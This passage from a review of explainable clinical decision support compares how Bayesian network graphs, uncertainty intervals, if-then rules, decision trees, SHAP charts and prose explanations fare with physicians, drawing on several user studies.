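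To reduce clutter, a program can remove or fade nodes that do not affect the answer. Removing them leaves a smaller picture, which may be the only practical option for a network the size of ALARM. Fading them keeps every node in its usual place and lets the physician see that the program included a variable but that it made little difference. Nyberg and colleagues fade the minor parts. They acknowledge that their approach suits only small networks, because it explains every arrow on a path.

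The researchers tested the display on 124 people recruited online in the UK, most of whom had little or no experience of Bayesian networks. On questions about a finding's effect, the paths behind it or its interaction with other findings, participants who saw the coloured and animated network gave more correct answers than those who saw a plain one. The researchers had made the explanations by hand. No clinical group has taken this test.

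### Percentages, bars and counts

A percentage is compact and exact, and a bar lets the reader compare several nodes at a glance. But bars show small probabilities poorly. On a bar 100 pixels wide, risks of 0.6% and 1.4% both fill about one pixel, although the second is more than twice the first.

Some programs use words instead of bars, and a badly chosen word can mislead more than a bar. *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) describes a program that turns a network's most probable explanation into sentences. It labels probabilities from 41% to 50% "not plausible", those from 51% to 60% "plausible" and those from 61% to 70% "possible". Many readers would swap the last two labels. The breathless patient's 47.5% probability of pneumonia would be labelled "not plausible", though it is high enough for the physician in the earlier example to start treatment.

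Another option is to give counts of patients, as the worked example did. Psychologists call these natural frequencies. The counts already include how common each disease is, so the reader does not have to combine a prior with a likelihood. The reader can also see explaining away by looking at a smaller group, the breathless patients who have heart failure.

Counts become harder to use as findings accumulate. Fourteen findings that are each present or absent have 16,384 possible combinations, so in a population of 4,000 imaginary patients, most combinations would have no patients. The program could start with millions of patients, but then the numbers become hard to picture. It could also report the result as "12 of 100 patients like this one", but that only restates the percentage. Natural frequencies are probably most useful for explaining one or two steps, such as the effect of the echocardiogram,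 and least useful as the format for every node.

### How certain the percentage is

The probabilities in a network's tables are estimates. The entry of 0.6 in the sepsis example from Agard and colleagues came from only 20 patients. If 1,200 of 2,000 patients had sepsis, the entry would also be 0.6, and the prediction would look the same on the screen, although it would be based on much more data.

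Bolt and colleagues take up this problem because clinicians asked them to. Their network, ENDORISK, estimates before surgery whether endometrial cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, which has a great impact on the choice of treatment. The intended users wanted to know how reliable each probability was. The team uses an existing formula, which adds up the uncertainty from every table entry that went into the answer:

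σ² ≈ Σ w² × p(1 − p) / m

Here p is a table entry, m is the number of patients it is based on plus one, and w is how quickly the answer changes when that entry changes. An entry of 0.6 based on 20 patients has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about one point for an entry based on 2,000. The program then fits a beta distribution with this variance around the predicted probability and uses it to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true probability.

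To illustrate the options, Bolt and colleagues built a simplified network with five diagnostic variables from the records of 328 patients. For one combination of findings, the probability of spread is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.1%. The uncertainty is about the same as if the estimate came from counting 245 similar patients, five of whom had spread. The example assumes that doctors consider a certain treatment only when the probability is above 15%, so this uncertainty does not affect the decision.

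They drew this result in three ways. The most detailed lists all the numbers, another plots the curve and marks the interval below it, and the simplest shows the interval in blue on a grey bar from 0 to 1. The team, which includes clinicians, considered the bar the clearest.

The choice of interval also affects how uncertain the result looks. Doctors here care mainly about whether the risk could be above the threshold, which favours an interval from zero to an upper limit. For a patient with a 66% probability of spread, that interval is 0% to 85.2%, while the usual two-sided interval is 38.8% to 87.8%. The first looks much less certain, although both come from the same data.

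Team discussions revealed that a doctor might also misread the upper end of the interval as the highest value the probability could reach after more tests. The invented pneumonia network shows why this is wrong. Its tables are exact by definition, so the interval around 47.5% would have no width, yet an echocardiogram would still move the probability to either 11.7% or 60.9%.

Bolt and colleagues therefore suggest showing separately how further tests could change the probability. A one-step display shows the probability after each possible result of each missing test, taken one at a time. A full display shows the probability after every combination of results. With six missing yes-or-no tests, the first needs 12 values and the second needs 64. The one-step display shows which single test would change the probability most, while the full display shows the best and worst cases. These proposals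 reflect the team's own views, and the researchers planned to study how other users interpret the intervals.

### What-if controls

A what-if control lets the physician choose which possibilities to see, whereas the program chooses them in the look-ahead displays. Liedeker and Cimiano built a prototype with such a control for patients who have suddenly lost consciousness. It distinguishes epilepsy, fainting and psychogenic seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have a psychological cause. The data came from questionnaires about 300 patients, 100 with each diagnosis, and the network uses 36 features. Its accuracy is about 80%, which the researchers consider reasonable for a system that leaves the final decision to the doctor.

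The doctor enters one finding at a time, and the program recalculates the three probabilities after each. It also suggests what to ask next. After the doctor enters chest pain and violent shaking, for example, the two most informative unknown features are a family history and whether the sight of blood triggered the episode. At any point, the doctor can ask how much the presence of another feature would change the diagnosis. She can also ask which symptoms would disappear if the patient did not have the disease, and which would remain if the disease were their only cause. The program can also show the network and a SHAP chart.

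Liedeker and Cimiano chose these explanations from the literature and from what a Bayesian network can compute. They planned a study with epilepsy specialists to find out which ones are useful, and another on whether users want all the information at once or only on request.

A what-if question can also identify the finding that a prediction depends on most. In *Explaining Bayesian networks*, Verhoeve, Bueno and Reijnen (2024) applied this kind of question to the full 18-node ENDORISK network. With no findings entered, the probability that the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes is about 9%. They simulated a high-risk patient whose probability was at least 70% and asked what it would have been without the abnormal cells in her smear. It would have been 10%, so almost the whole increase depended on that one result. A doctor might want to check the smear again before acting on the prediction.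 Verhoeve and colleagues also used the method of Kyrimi and Marsh to produce a table of influential findings, and planned to evaluate both explanations in interviews with experts and non-experts.

A program that offers what-if answers unprompted has to choose among many true ones. Designers often assume that causes close to the outcome explain it best. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, with 49 people recruited through social media and email. Participants never saw a network. They read about someone with heartburn, a car accident or a loan application, and chose the more useful of two answers about what could have gone differently. For heartburn, one pair was "you had less stomach acid", a direct cause, and "you ate a banana", which is less direct but something a person can do.

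Participants preferred the answer they considered easier to act on in 64% of choices. The preference was strongest for heartburn (70%) and was not statistically significant for loans (57%). An answer's closeness to the outcome made no overall difference. Participants agreed with the researchers about which answer was easier to act on in only 396 of 637 choices, so designers cannot safely rely on intuition to label variables "actionable". The risk is even greater in hospitals, where a patient, a nurse and a surgeon can act on different things.

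### A system for laryngeal cancer

The clearest example of a complete clinical display comes from Leipzig, where researchers worked with physicians on a causal network for treating cancer of the larynx. In *A Visual Approach to Explainable Clinical Decision Support*, Müller, Stöhr and colleagues (2019) criticise most earlier work for drawing the network but neglecting its result. Physicians normally start with a patient's examination results and interpret them using guidelines and experience, so the Leipzig display also starts with the examination results.

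Müller, Stoehr and colleagues (2020), in *A Visual Approach to Explainable Computerized Clinical Decision Support*, describe four linked views:

| View | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| Findings | A symbol for every finding, with its relevance to the result |
| Outcomes | The recommendation, clinical scores and tumour stage, with their certainty |
| Documents | Related text, such as guidelines and details of therapies |
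| Reasoning | A guided route through the network, and the effect of new or changed findings |

The 2019 version shows how a physician would use the program to determine the stage of a tumour, which depends on its size and how far it has spread. She begins with the predicted stage and the findings that influenced it most, which the program lists in order of relevance. It separates supporting findings from contradicting ones and marks any finding that changes the recommendation with a grey circle. If the list is long, she can search for a particular finding. When a new result arrives during a meeting, she enters it and compares the outcomes before and after the change. She can then open the relevant documents and, for more detail, explore the causal links in the network.

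The grey circle marks findings that change the decision, which a ranking by impact does not show. Suppose again that the physician treats for pneumonia above 40%. A finding that moves the probability from 38% to 42% changes what she does, while one that moves it from 60% to 90% does not, even though its impact is far larger. A physician with little time could check the circled findings first, since an error in one of them would matter most.

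The guided route addresses the size of the network by showing the physician a result first and then letting her explore the connections behind it, so she does not see every node and arrow at once. This is a form of layered explanation.

Two ear, nose and throat specialists assessed the 2019 version, found it trustworthy and recommended it for routine use. Six specialists assessed the 2020 version and judged it to be tailored to what physicians need in order to understand such a system. Both assessments are expert opinions about the design, from the specialty it was designed for. Neither measured whether physicians reach better or faster decisions with the four views, or whether they notice when the network is wrong.

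The group's next system was for the people who build networks. Normally a medical expert supplies the knowledge and a computer scientist constructs the model. This takes a long time, the computer scientist may make medical decisions, and the medical expert can end up with a network she does not understand. *Visual Assistance in Development and Validation of Bayesian Networks* (Müller-Sielaff, Beladi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the process so that medical researchers could build and check a network mostly on their own. The group demonstrated the tool with data from endometrial cancer patients and evaluated it with six medical researchers in gynaecology. Someone who has placed the arrows herself presumably finds them easier to read, but colleagues who use the finished network on a ward do not get that benefit.

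### A murder case as a test of understanding

*Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of explaining a Bayesian network by how well people felt they understood them. The team wanted to improve medical explanations, but clinicians were hard to recruit during the pandemic, so the survey used a murder case that anyone could follow. In the case, Mark is dead with stab wounds and Jane has testified that she had a knife. Each participant played a detective whose assistants had summarised the case in several formats.

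All the formats came from the same network. One was a tree of arguments, based on the support graphs of Timmer and colleagues. Another described competing scenarios, as a police report might. A third was a table with the three levels of detail from Kyrimi and Marsh, and a fourth gave the most probable explanation in sentences. Participants also saw the plain network, which the researchers presented as if it were another explanation method.

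An earlier report, *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), gives results for 20 people from various professions. Three had basic knowledge of Bayesian networks, nine had heard of them and eight had not. The plain network and the scenarios were voted the easiest to understand, with 11 votes, and 11 people thought the plain network gave the most insight. The table received 11 votes as the most confusing format, and 13 people could not reach a conclusion from it. Scenarios left people with the fewest doubts, and 12 people reached a conclusion from them without any.

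In their comments on the displays, participants asked nine times what the percentages meant, seven times what the arrows meant or how the researchers had produced the pictures, and six times what the colours meant. Five people found the label "infinite" on some steps of the argument tree confusing, and six found the computer-generated sentences unnatural. A legend or a better label would answer many of these basic questions.

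Butz's doctoral thesis includes this work. In its summary, Butz reports that most participants found the graph the easiest format but that people could misinterpret it, and advises against relying on the graph alone. In 2024, Butz and colleagues recommended that designers combine the graph with short sentences.

The result is encouraging for causal graphs, but it is weak evidence about physicians. The researchers recorded whether people felt they understood, but did not check whether they actually did. This matters especially for graphs, because someone who takes every arrow as a one-way flow of information will find the graph easy to read and will misunderstand explaining away. The murder case also came from the researchers who had developed the scenario method, which may have favoured that format. The table did poorly partly because its designers had not explained terms such as "level"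 and "average scenario" for lay readers.

### Ten clinicians and three explanations

When clinicians compared a Bayesian network with other kinds of explanation, they liked it least. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) recruited ten experienced clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five specializing in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The clinicians considered whether patients who had come to the emergency room with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. The patients were real cases from the same hospital, each described by 23 inputs, including age, symptoms, other illnesses, two blood tests and features from a chest X-ray.

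The clinicians first watched a video about the task and the explanations, then each assessed ten cases. For each case, they saw the patient's data and three explanations in random order. One was a Bayesian network, which explained its own prediction. The other two were a SHAP chart and a small decision tree, readable as a series of if-then rules, produced by the program AraucanaXAI. Both explained the prediction of a separate boosted decision tree model. The clinicians rated from 1 to 6 how intuitively understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them make a proper decision. At the end of each case, they chose the most suitable explanation and said whether they agreed with the prediction.

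| | SHAP chart | Decision tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | Boosted trees | Boosted trees | The network itself |
| Ratings for understanding and usefulness | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| First choice, emergency medicine | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| First choice, ten or more years' experience | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Average time, two clinicians | 17 seconds | Over 30 seconds | 20 to 30 seconds |

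The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP more strongly, choosing it in 72% of cases. The table's percentages for the network are the remainder after subtracting those for SHAP and the tree. Ratings of the network differed significantly with specialty and experience, while ratings of SHAP and the tree did not. Two clinicians assessed each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement in rating any of the three explanations.

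The times come from two clinicians, one from each specialty, who thought aloud as they worked. They often skipped the network because they did not understand it, so the 20 to 30 seconds they spent on it is not a good estimate of how long it takes to read one. A longer time did not always mean a worse explanation. The tree took longest, but the emergency physician liked it because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Thinking aloud also slows people down and makes it hard to tell when they have moved from one explanation to the next.

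The clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of cases on average, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, their 86 agreements across 100 assessments must include at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The two who thought aloud each agreed with nine predictions out of ten. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, and was lowest (70% to 80%) among the three clinicians already familiar with AI. The two who had expressed scepticism about AI still agreed 90% of the time.

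Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, and it probably is, but several features of the study make its extent uncertain. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what had happened to the patient during the pandemic. Many of these cases seem to have been borderline, so a competent physician might reasonably have agreed with the AI. The clinicians also saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not turn participants against the explanations, but it may have led them to trust the later predictions too much. The researchers also did not record what each clinician would have decided without the AI. And because they asked about agreement only after showing all three explanations, the results can't show whether the network, the chart or the tree made clinicians more likely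 to accept a wrong prediction. The explanation clinicians liked best could have been the most misleading, or the network might have helped them catch errors if they had read it.

Orłowska (2024), in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, analyses the same evidence from ten clinicians in more detail and concludes that the network was neither understandable nor helpful and demanded too much mental effort.

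Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the network scored low either because its display was unclear or because the video didn't teach clinicians how to read it. Their data cannot separate the two. Training may be to blame, because the other explanations needed less of it. A chart in which longer bars matter more is easy to grasp, and doctors already use flowcharts, but reading a network requires knowing the rules for when information passes between variables. Nyberg and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial with a pass mark and then a second tutorial on the explanations, but every group still did poorly at working out for themselves how a new finding would affect the target. One video was therefore unlikely to be enough. The differences between specialties and experience levels also suggest that the reader's background affected the scores.

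The argument for blaming the design is that people with no training chose the plain graph as the easiest format in the murder survey. However, they were reading a simple story, and the alternatives included a table full of unexplained terms. The clinicians in Pavia had 23 inputs and a simple bar chart next to the network. A SHAP chart ranks the inputs, while a network without a comparable summary leaves the reader to rank them. The Leipzig display tries to solve this problem by showing the ranked findings first.

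Poor design and too little training probably both contributed, and they are related because a better display needs less teaching. The task in the Pavia comparison may also have mattered. Clinicians had to decide between admission and discharge, and a list of the main risk factors may be enough for that. A causal graph is more useful when findings interact, as when heart failure explains away pneumonia. A fairer test would take a single network's predictions for such cases, show some clinicians a ranked chart and others a guided graph, and record their decisions before and after.

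## If-then rules, decision trees and ranked charts

A physician deciding whether to treat may not need a graph. A rule such as "IF the patient is breathless AND does not have heart failure THEN pneumonia" gives her two facts she can check without knowing how information travels through a network. An if-then rule lists conditions that together suffice for the model's prediction. A decision tree arranges such conditions as a flowchart. A ranked chart instead shows how much each input raised or lowered the prediction.

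### Turning probabilities into rules

A Bayesian network gives a probability, but a rule needs a definite answer, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose it is 50%, and the physician knows whether the patient is breathless and whether the patient has heart failure. The invented network then gives four results:

| Breathless | Heart failure | Probability of pneumonia | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
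| Yes | No | 60.9% | Pneumonia |
| Yes | Yes | 11.7% | No pneumonia |
| No | No | 3.4% | No pneumonia |
| No | Yes | 2.7% | No pneumonia |

Two rules reproduce the last column: IF breathless AND no heart failure THEN pneumonia, and OTHERWISE no pneumonia. They are easy to remember, but they leave out the probabilities. A physician who read only the first rule would not know that about four in ten of the patients it covers do not have pneumonia. The second rule treats a breathless patient with heart failure the same as a patient with neither condition, although pneumonia is more than three times as likely in the breathless patient. The rules also leave out why heart failure matters, which is that it can account for the breathlessness.

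*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a program that converts a network and a cut-off into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same yes-or-no answer as the network for every combination of findings. The program can then search for the smallest set of findings that guarantees the answer, whatever the other findings are.

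For the breathless patient with heart failure, that set contains only heart failure, because the probability of pneumonia is below 50% with or without breathlessness. The shortest rule is therefore "IF heart failure THEN no pneumonia". The rule is correct, but a physician could easily take it to mean that heart failure protects against pneumonia, when heart failure by itself does not change the probability of pneumonia.

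The program can also list which of a patient's positive findings are enough for a positive result. For the breathless patient without heart failure, the list contains only breathlessness. It omits the absence of heart failure, even though the answer would be no if heart failure were present. Shih and colleagues point out that this kind of list is more intuitive for models in which an extra positive finding can never turn a yes into a no. Explaining away breaks that condition, as heart failure does in this example.

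### Anchors

Exact conversion is difficult for large networks, and hospitals also use other kinds of models, such as neural networks. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead presents a method that finds rules by experiment. It only requires running the model many times, so it works with any model.

An anchor is a rule that is true of this patient and has a further property: while its conditions hold, changing the other inputs rarely changes the prediction. If x is the patient, z an altered copy and f the model, the rule's precision is

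precision = P( f(z) = f(x) | the rule's conditions hold for z )

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95%. They also measure a rule's coverage, the share of all cases it applies to. The program starts from a rule with no conditions. It tries adding each possible condition, tests the resulting rules on altered copies of the patient's data, keeps the ten most precise and extends those in the same way. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the required precision.

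The way the program alters the copies can determine which findings appear in the rule. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the values that the rule mentions and sample the rest of the row from the data. Consider the rule "IF breathless THEN pneumonia" for the breathless patient without heart failure. If the program takes the heart failure value from a randomly chosen patient, it will be "absent" 95% of the time, so the rule just reaches the threshold. But only 72.8% of breathless patients are free of heart failure. The rule could therefore pass the test while omitting a finding that reverses the answer for more than a quarter of the patients it covers. Medical findings tend to occur together, so this problem probably arises with real data too.

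Rules also get longer when a prediction is borderline. In one example in *Anchors*, a model gives a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the rule needs nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation. Almost any change would have altered the prediction. The length is a useful warning that the case is close, but the physician would get the hardest rules to read for the patients she is probably least sure about.

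Ribeiro and colleagues cite experiments from 2007 and 2009 in which users preferred rules to the alternatives, trusted them more and understood them better. They also cite later work in which short, separate rules were easier to interpret than trees. They then ran their own test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw either anchors or explanations from LIME, which scores each input, as SHAP does. They had to predict what a model would do with new cases, or answer "I don't know".

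After one explanation of the income model, students with an anchor were right in every prediction they made, compared with 68% for students with LIME. They took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5, and attempted far fewer cases (43% against 89%), since they could tell when the rule did not apply. The advantage in accuracy was not consistent. For the income model, it disappeared after a second explanation (87% for anchors against 90% for LIME). For a model of reoffending, the two were about equal after one explanation, but after two, students were right 96% of the time with anchors and 73% with LIME. Students were faster with anchors each time.

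This test measured the students' understanding, so it is more informative than a survey of preferences. But the students only had to predict the model's answer, whereas a physician also has to judge whether that answer is right for her patient.

### Rules from a small tree

Another way to get a rule is to build a decision tree that imitates the model for patients similar to this one. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe a program called LORE that does this in four steps:

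1. It generates artificial cases similar to the real one, aiming for half with the same prediction and half with a different one.
2. It fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for those cases.
3. It follows the real case through the tree and joins the conditions along that path into a rule.
4. It looks for branches that end in a different answer and need the fewest changes to the case.

The last step produces counterfactual rules, which describe what would have led to a different prediction. In the paper's example, a model refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job. The rule behind the refusal is that the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and asks for more than 5,000. Under one counterfactual rule, the model would grant the loan to someone over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less.

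A tree for the pneumonia network could split patients first by breathlessness and then by heart failure. The path for a patient with both gives "IF breathless AND heart failure THEN no pneumonia", and the neighbouring branch gives the counterfactual "IF breathless AND no heart failure THEN pneumonia". From these branches, a physician could at least work out that heart failure matters in breathless patients. A tree that split by heart failure first would classify every patient identically but explain this patient's result differently, because the path would end after the first split, at "IF heart failure THEN no pneumonia".

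The tree also only imitates the original model. LORE trains it on artificial cases near the real one, and where the tree differs from the model, the rule describes how the tree makes its prediction rather than how the model does.

### The same patient in a ranked chart

Ranked charts avoid cut-offs by working with the probability itself. A finding's weight can depend on the order in which the physician enters the findings, so SHAP averages that weight over every possible order.

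The breathless patient with heart failure has only two findings, so there are two orders. If breathlessness comes first, it raises the probability of pneumonia by 37.5 percentage points, and heart failure then lowers it by 35.8. If heart failure comes first, it changes nothing, and breathlessness adds 1.7 points. The averages are +19.6 for breathlessness and −17.9 for heart failure, which add up to the overall rise of 1.7 points. (SHAP programs differ in how they treat an unknown input. This calculation uses the network's own probabilities.)

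| Explanation | What the physician would see for this patient |
|---|---|
| Shortest rule | IF heart failure THEN no pneumonia |
| Tree that starts with breathlessness | Breathless: yes → heart failure: yes → no pneumonia |
| Counterfactual | Without heart failure, the prediction would be pneumonia |
| Ranked chart | Breathlessness +19.6 points, heart failure −17.9 points |

The chart shows that two strong influences nearly cancel out, which the shortest rule omits. But the chart doesn't show that heart failure lowers the probability of pneumonia only because the patient is breathless. A physician might expect heart failure to lower it by about 18 points in other patients too.

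### Nurses and physicians compare three types

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of these formats by clinicians. The study recruited nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine from two US health systems. Of the 62 who started the online survey, 39 finished it, including 21 nurses and 17 physicians. They took 48 minutes on average.

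The model was a neural network that estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers had trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, with 55 inputs recorded over time. They took five high-risk patients from the training data and altered some of their measurements to create synthetic cases, which an expert clinician checked for realism.

For each case, participants looked at a table of the patient's data and ranked the five features they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order. The ranked chart was more complicated than a plain bar chart because it plotted each important input over time and added red bars to show how much each measurement contributed. The counterfactual plotted the changes that would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold. The rule, produced by Anchors, was a list of conditions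 in text.

After each explanation, participants could revise their ranking. They also rated, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), whether the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, whether it had increased their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation.

| Average result during the cases | Ranked chart | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
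| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank the participant changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The ranked chart did best on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant after adjustment for the case, the order and the participants' characteristics. But the ratings differed by only about 0.2 points on a scale with a range of four points. When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Their understanding of rules (0.82) was almost as high as that of charts (0.85), perhaps because they had become used to reading rules. Participants still rated charts as the biggest influence on their view of which features mattered.

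Participants commented more favorably on charts than on rules or counterfactuals. Of the 24 who commented on charts, 15 were positive, compared with 5 of 25 for rules and 4 of 23 for counterfactuals. Seeing the explanations also raised physicians' average rating of how important explanations are from 1.50 to 1.89, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0.

The design may have favoured the charts, which included every feature in the other two explanations and so gave participants more information that could change their minds. The ranking task used to measure influence also suits a format that shows how important each feature is. The rules appeared as text and the other explanations as graphs, so part of the difference could be due to presentation. Participants reported their own understanding, and the study didn't test it. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and the expert agreed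 that they looked high-risk, so the study can't show which type of explanation would help a clinician notice a false alarm.

Eighteen of the 39 participants (46%) wanted to see several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Thirty of 39 preferred a chart with only the top few features, and 32 of 38 preferred a rule with only the few most important conditions.

That second request is hard to meet. The rules in the study had two to six conditions, the number the program needed to make the prediction secure. If a designer removed some of them, the rest might no longer suffice, and the result would then be a short list of important features presented as a rule.

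### Heart specialists, paediatricians and psychiatrists

Cardiovascular specialists had the opposite complaint about a very short rule. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The 15 participants discussed one patient whose heart failure a model predicted would worsen. They saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and a rule from Anchors. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last.

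The rule had only two conditions, both laboratory values, and gave a risk of 67% to 100%. Ten participants thought it added little to what they already knew, and one cardiologist objected that such a wide range would not help decide which patient to see first. Others liked its speed and clear cut-offs. Some thought it would suit a discharge letter or a doctor working outside her own specialty, who might not already know that the two values matter.

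The counterfactuals caused more serious misunderstandings. Six participants first read the three alternative scenarios as measurements of one patient over time. Several warned that some of the changes were impossible to make or would be dangerous if taken as advice. For example, the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin, which might prompt an inappropriate blood transfusion.

The interviews covered only one example of each format, so a better rule might have done better. Haas and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which eleven clinicians liked weighted rules because they resembled clinical reasoning, but considered them less suitable for complex cases.

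Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) present a more helpful design for rules in *Human-centered XAI*. They showed six Dutch paediatricians 12 mock-up displays for a fictitious system that had diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in a seven-year-old girl. One display let the doctor choose another diagnosis and used rules to explain why the system had preferred ADHD. It printed the girl's value beside each threshold, so the doctor could see how far she had exceeded it.

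The paediatricians rated nearly all the displays as understandable, although one did not understand the counterfactuals. All six agreed that bars showing supporting and contradicting information helped them understand the system. They rated each display separately and did not use any of them to make decisions, so the study is better evidence of what doctors want to know than of which format works best.

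The formats may differ more when the advice is wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, read descriptions of patients with depression and chose antidepressants for them. Some descriptions came with a simulated recommendation that a panel of experts judged either good or bad. The explanation could show four features from the patient's history or relevant rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

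Without any recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average, where 1 meant always choosing the experts' best option. When a bad recommendation came with the list of features, they scored 0.262, a significant drop. When it came with the rules of thumb, they scored 0.327, which was not significantly below the baseline. The difference between the two explanations was not significant, so these results only weakly suggest that rules of thumb offer some protection against bad recommendations.

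This tentative evidence also concerns rules of thumb that two expert psychopharmacologists wrote from medical knowledge. A clinician could compare those rules with the recommendation and perhaps notice a conflict. A rule from Anchors describes the model's behaviour, so when the model is wrong, the rule describes the error. Clinicians did not rate either explanation as significantly more helpful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

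### Three drawings of the same method

The preference for ranked charts may come partly from how researchers draw them. For *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) surveyed 206 clinicians through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Their model predicted whether an intensive care patient would soon need a breathing tube, from ten variables over seven hours. They presented SHAP values, with time included, as a bar chart, a heatmap and a force plot, which shows inputs raising or lowering the prediction.

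The survey combined objective comprehension questions with ratings. Clinicians judged the heatmap the most useful and the closest to the way they work, although all three drawings came from the same method. Xian and colleagues did not test rules or causal graphs. But their result makes it risky to conclude from the Brown or Pavia studies that one type of explanation is better than another, because those studies showed each type in only one design.

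### When rules help and when they mislead

Rules are most promising where clinicians already work with explicit conditions, as does the emergency physician who liked the decision tree in the study by Bergomi and colleagues. Rules may also help when the decision has only two or three options and the conditions are few, familiar and quick to check.

Sharp cut-offs are a problem even in short rules. Anchors has to divide continuous measurements into bands, which can lose detail and create arbitrary thresholds, according to a guide from the Alan Turing Institute. One rule in the survey by Brown and colleagues included a heart rate above 92, but a patient at 91 is hardly safer. Some of the German participants were unsure where the thresholds had come from, while one liked having cut-offs to keep at hand. Using them that way could be a mistake, because a threshold from Anchors applies only to one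 model and together with the rule's other conditions, not as a general limit for deciding when a patient needs attention.

Readers may also misread a rule's "if" as "only if". A patient who does not meet one of the rule's conditions can still be at high risk for other reasons, and the rule gives no information about that patient. Printing the probability beside the rule would help with borderline cases but would not prevent this error.

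The most dangerous misreading is to take the conditions as causes. The rule with the heart rate also required the patient's inspired oxygen to be above 21%. Air is 21% oxygen, so this condition means the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Staff give oxygen to patients who are already struggling to breathe, which is presumably why the condition predicts deterioration. The matching counterfactual lowered the oxygen, along with the heart and breathing rates, to bring the predicted risk below the threshold. This describes the model accurately, but a clinician who followed it as advice would withdraw oxygen from a patient who needs it.

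## Graphs compared with prose

An if-then rule is short because it leaves out most of the reasoning, which prose can include. For the breathless patient with confirmed heart failure, an explanation might read: "Breathlessness alone would raise the probability of pneumonia to 47.5%. But heart failure already accounts for the breathlessness, so the probability is only 11.7%." A physician can read this in a few seconds without knowing what an arrow means, and she is unlikely to conclude that heart failure protects against pneumonia. Language models also use prose by default for rationales, the reasons they state for their answers. The argument for graphs therefore depends mainly on longer explanations, in which the reader must connect many statements.

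### Why long prose is hard to check

Prose has to present branching reasoning in a single sequence, which can separate findings that affect each other. Suppose a patient in the six-node network has a fever, is breathless and has swollen ankles, and nobody has examined the heart. The fever and the breathlessness each raise the probability of pneumonia, while the swollen ankles lower it by pointing to heart failure. The reader has to notice that the ankles change how much the breathlessness counts, and with a dozen findings, the sentences about the two might be several paragraphs apart.

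Checking such an explanation takes more work than reading it. If the physician knows that a blood pressure drug caused the patient's swollen ankles, she has to find every later sentence that relied on heart failure, and nothing in the text marks them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAPHIONALE* that text cannot directly show how reasons branch, combine or eliminate alternatives, so readers have to reconstruct the logic themselves. They also cite a limit of roughly four to seven items for visual working memory. Headings and bullet points make passages easier to find, but the reader still has to work out which ones depend on each other.

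### When a diagram saves work

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) is the classic account of why diagrams help. Larkin and Simon call a text and a diagram informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in one from the other. The two are computationally equivalent only if every inference is also as quick and easy in one as in the other. A diagram can therefore be better than a text with the same information, because it takes less work to use.

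Larkin and Simon divide that work into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the pieces of information that belong together. A text arranges them in a sequence, while a diagram arranges them by location and can put everything needed for one step in the same place. In a geometry problem that Larkin and Simon analyse, a typical step uses about ten pieces of information. By their estimate, finding them in a list would take about 240 checks, compared with 24 to 48 in a diagram that groups them in one or two places.

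Recognition means noticing that the information matches something the reader already knows. The peak of a curve is obvious on a plot but hard to spot in a table of coordinates. Larkin and Simon think diagrams help at least as much by making recognition easier as by reducing search. Inference means drawing the conclusion, and the geometry problem took four inferences with or without the diagram.

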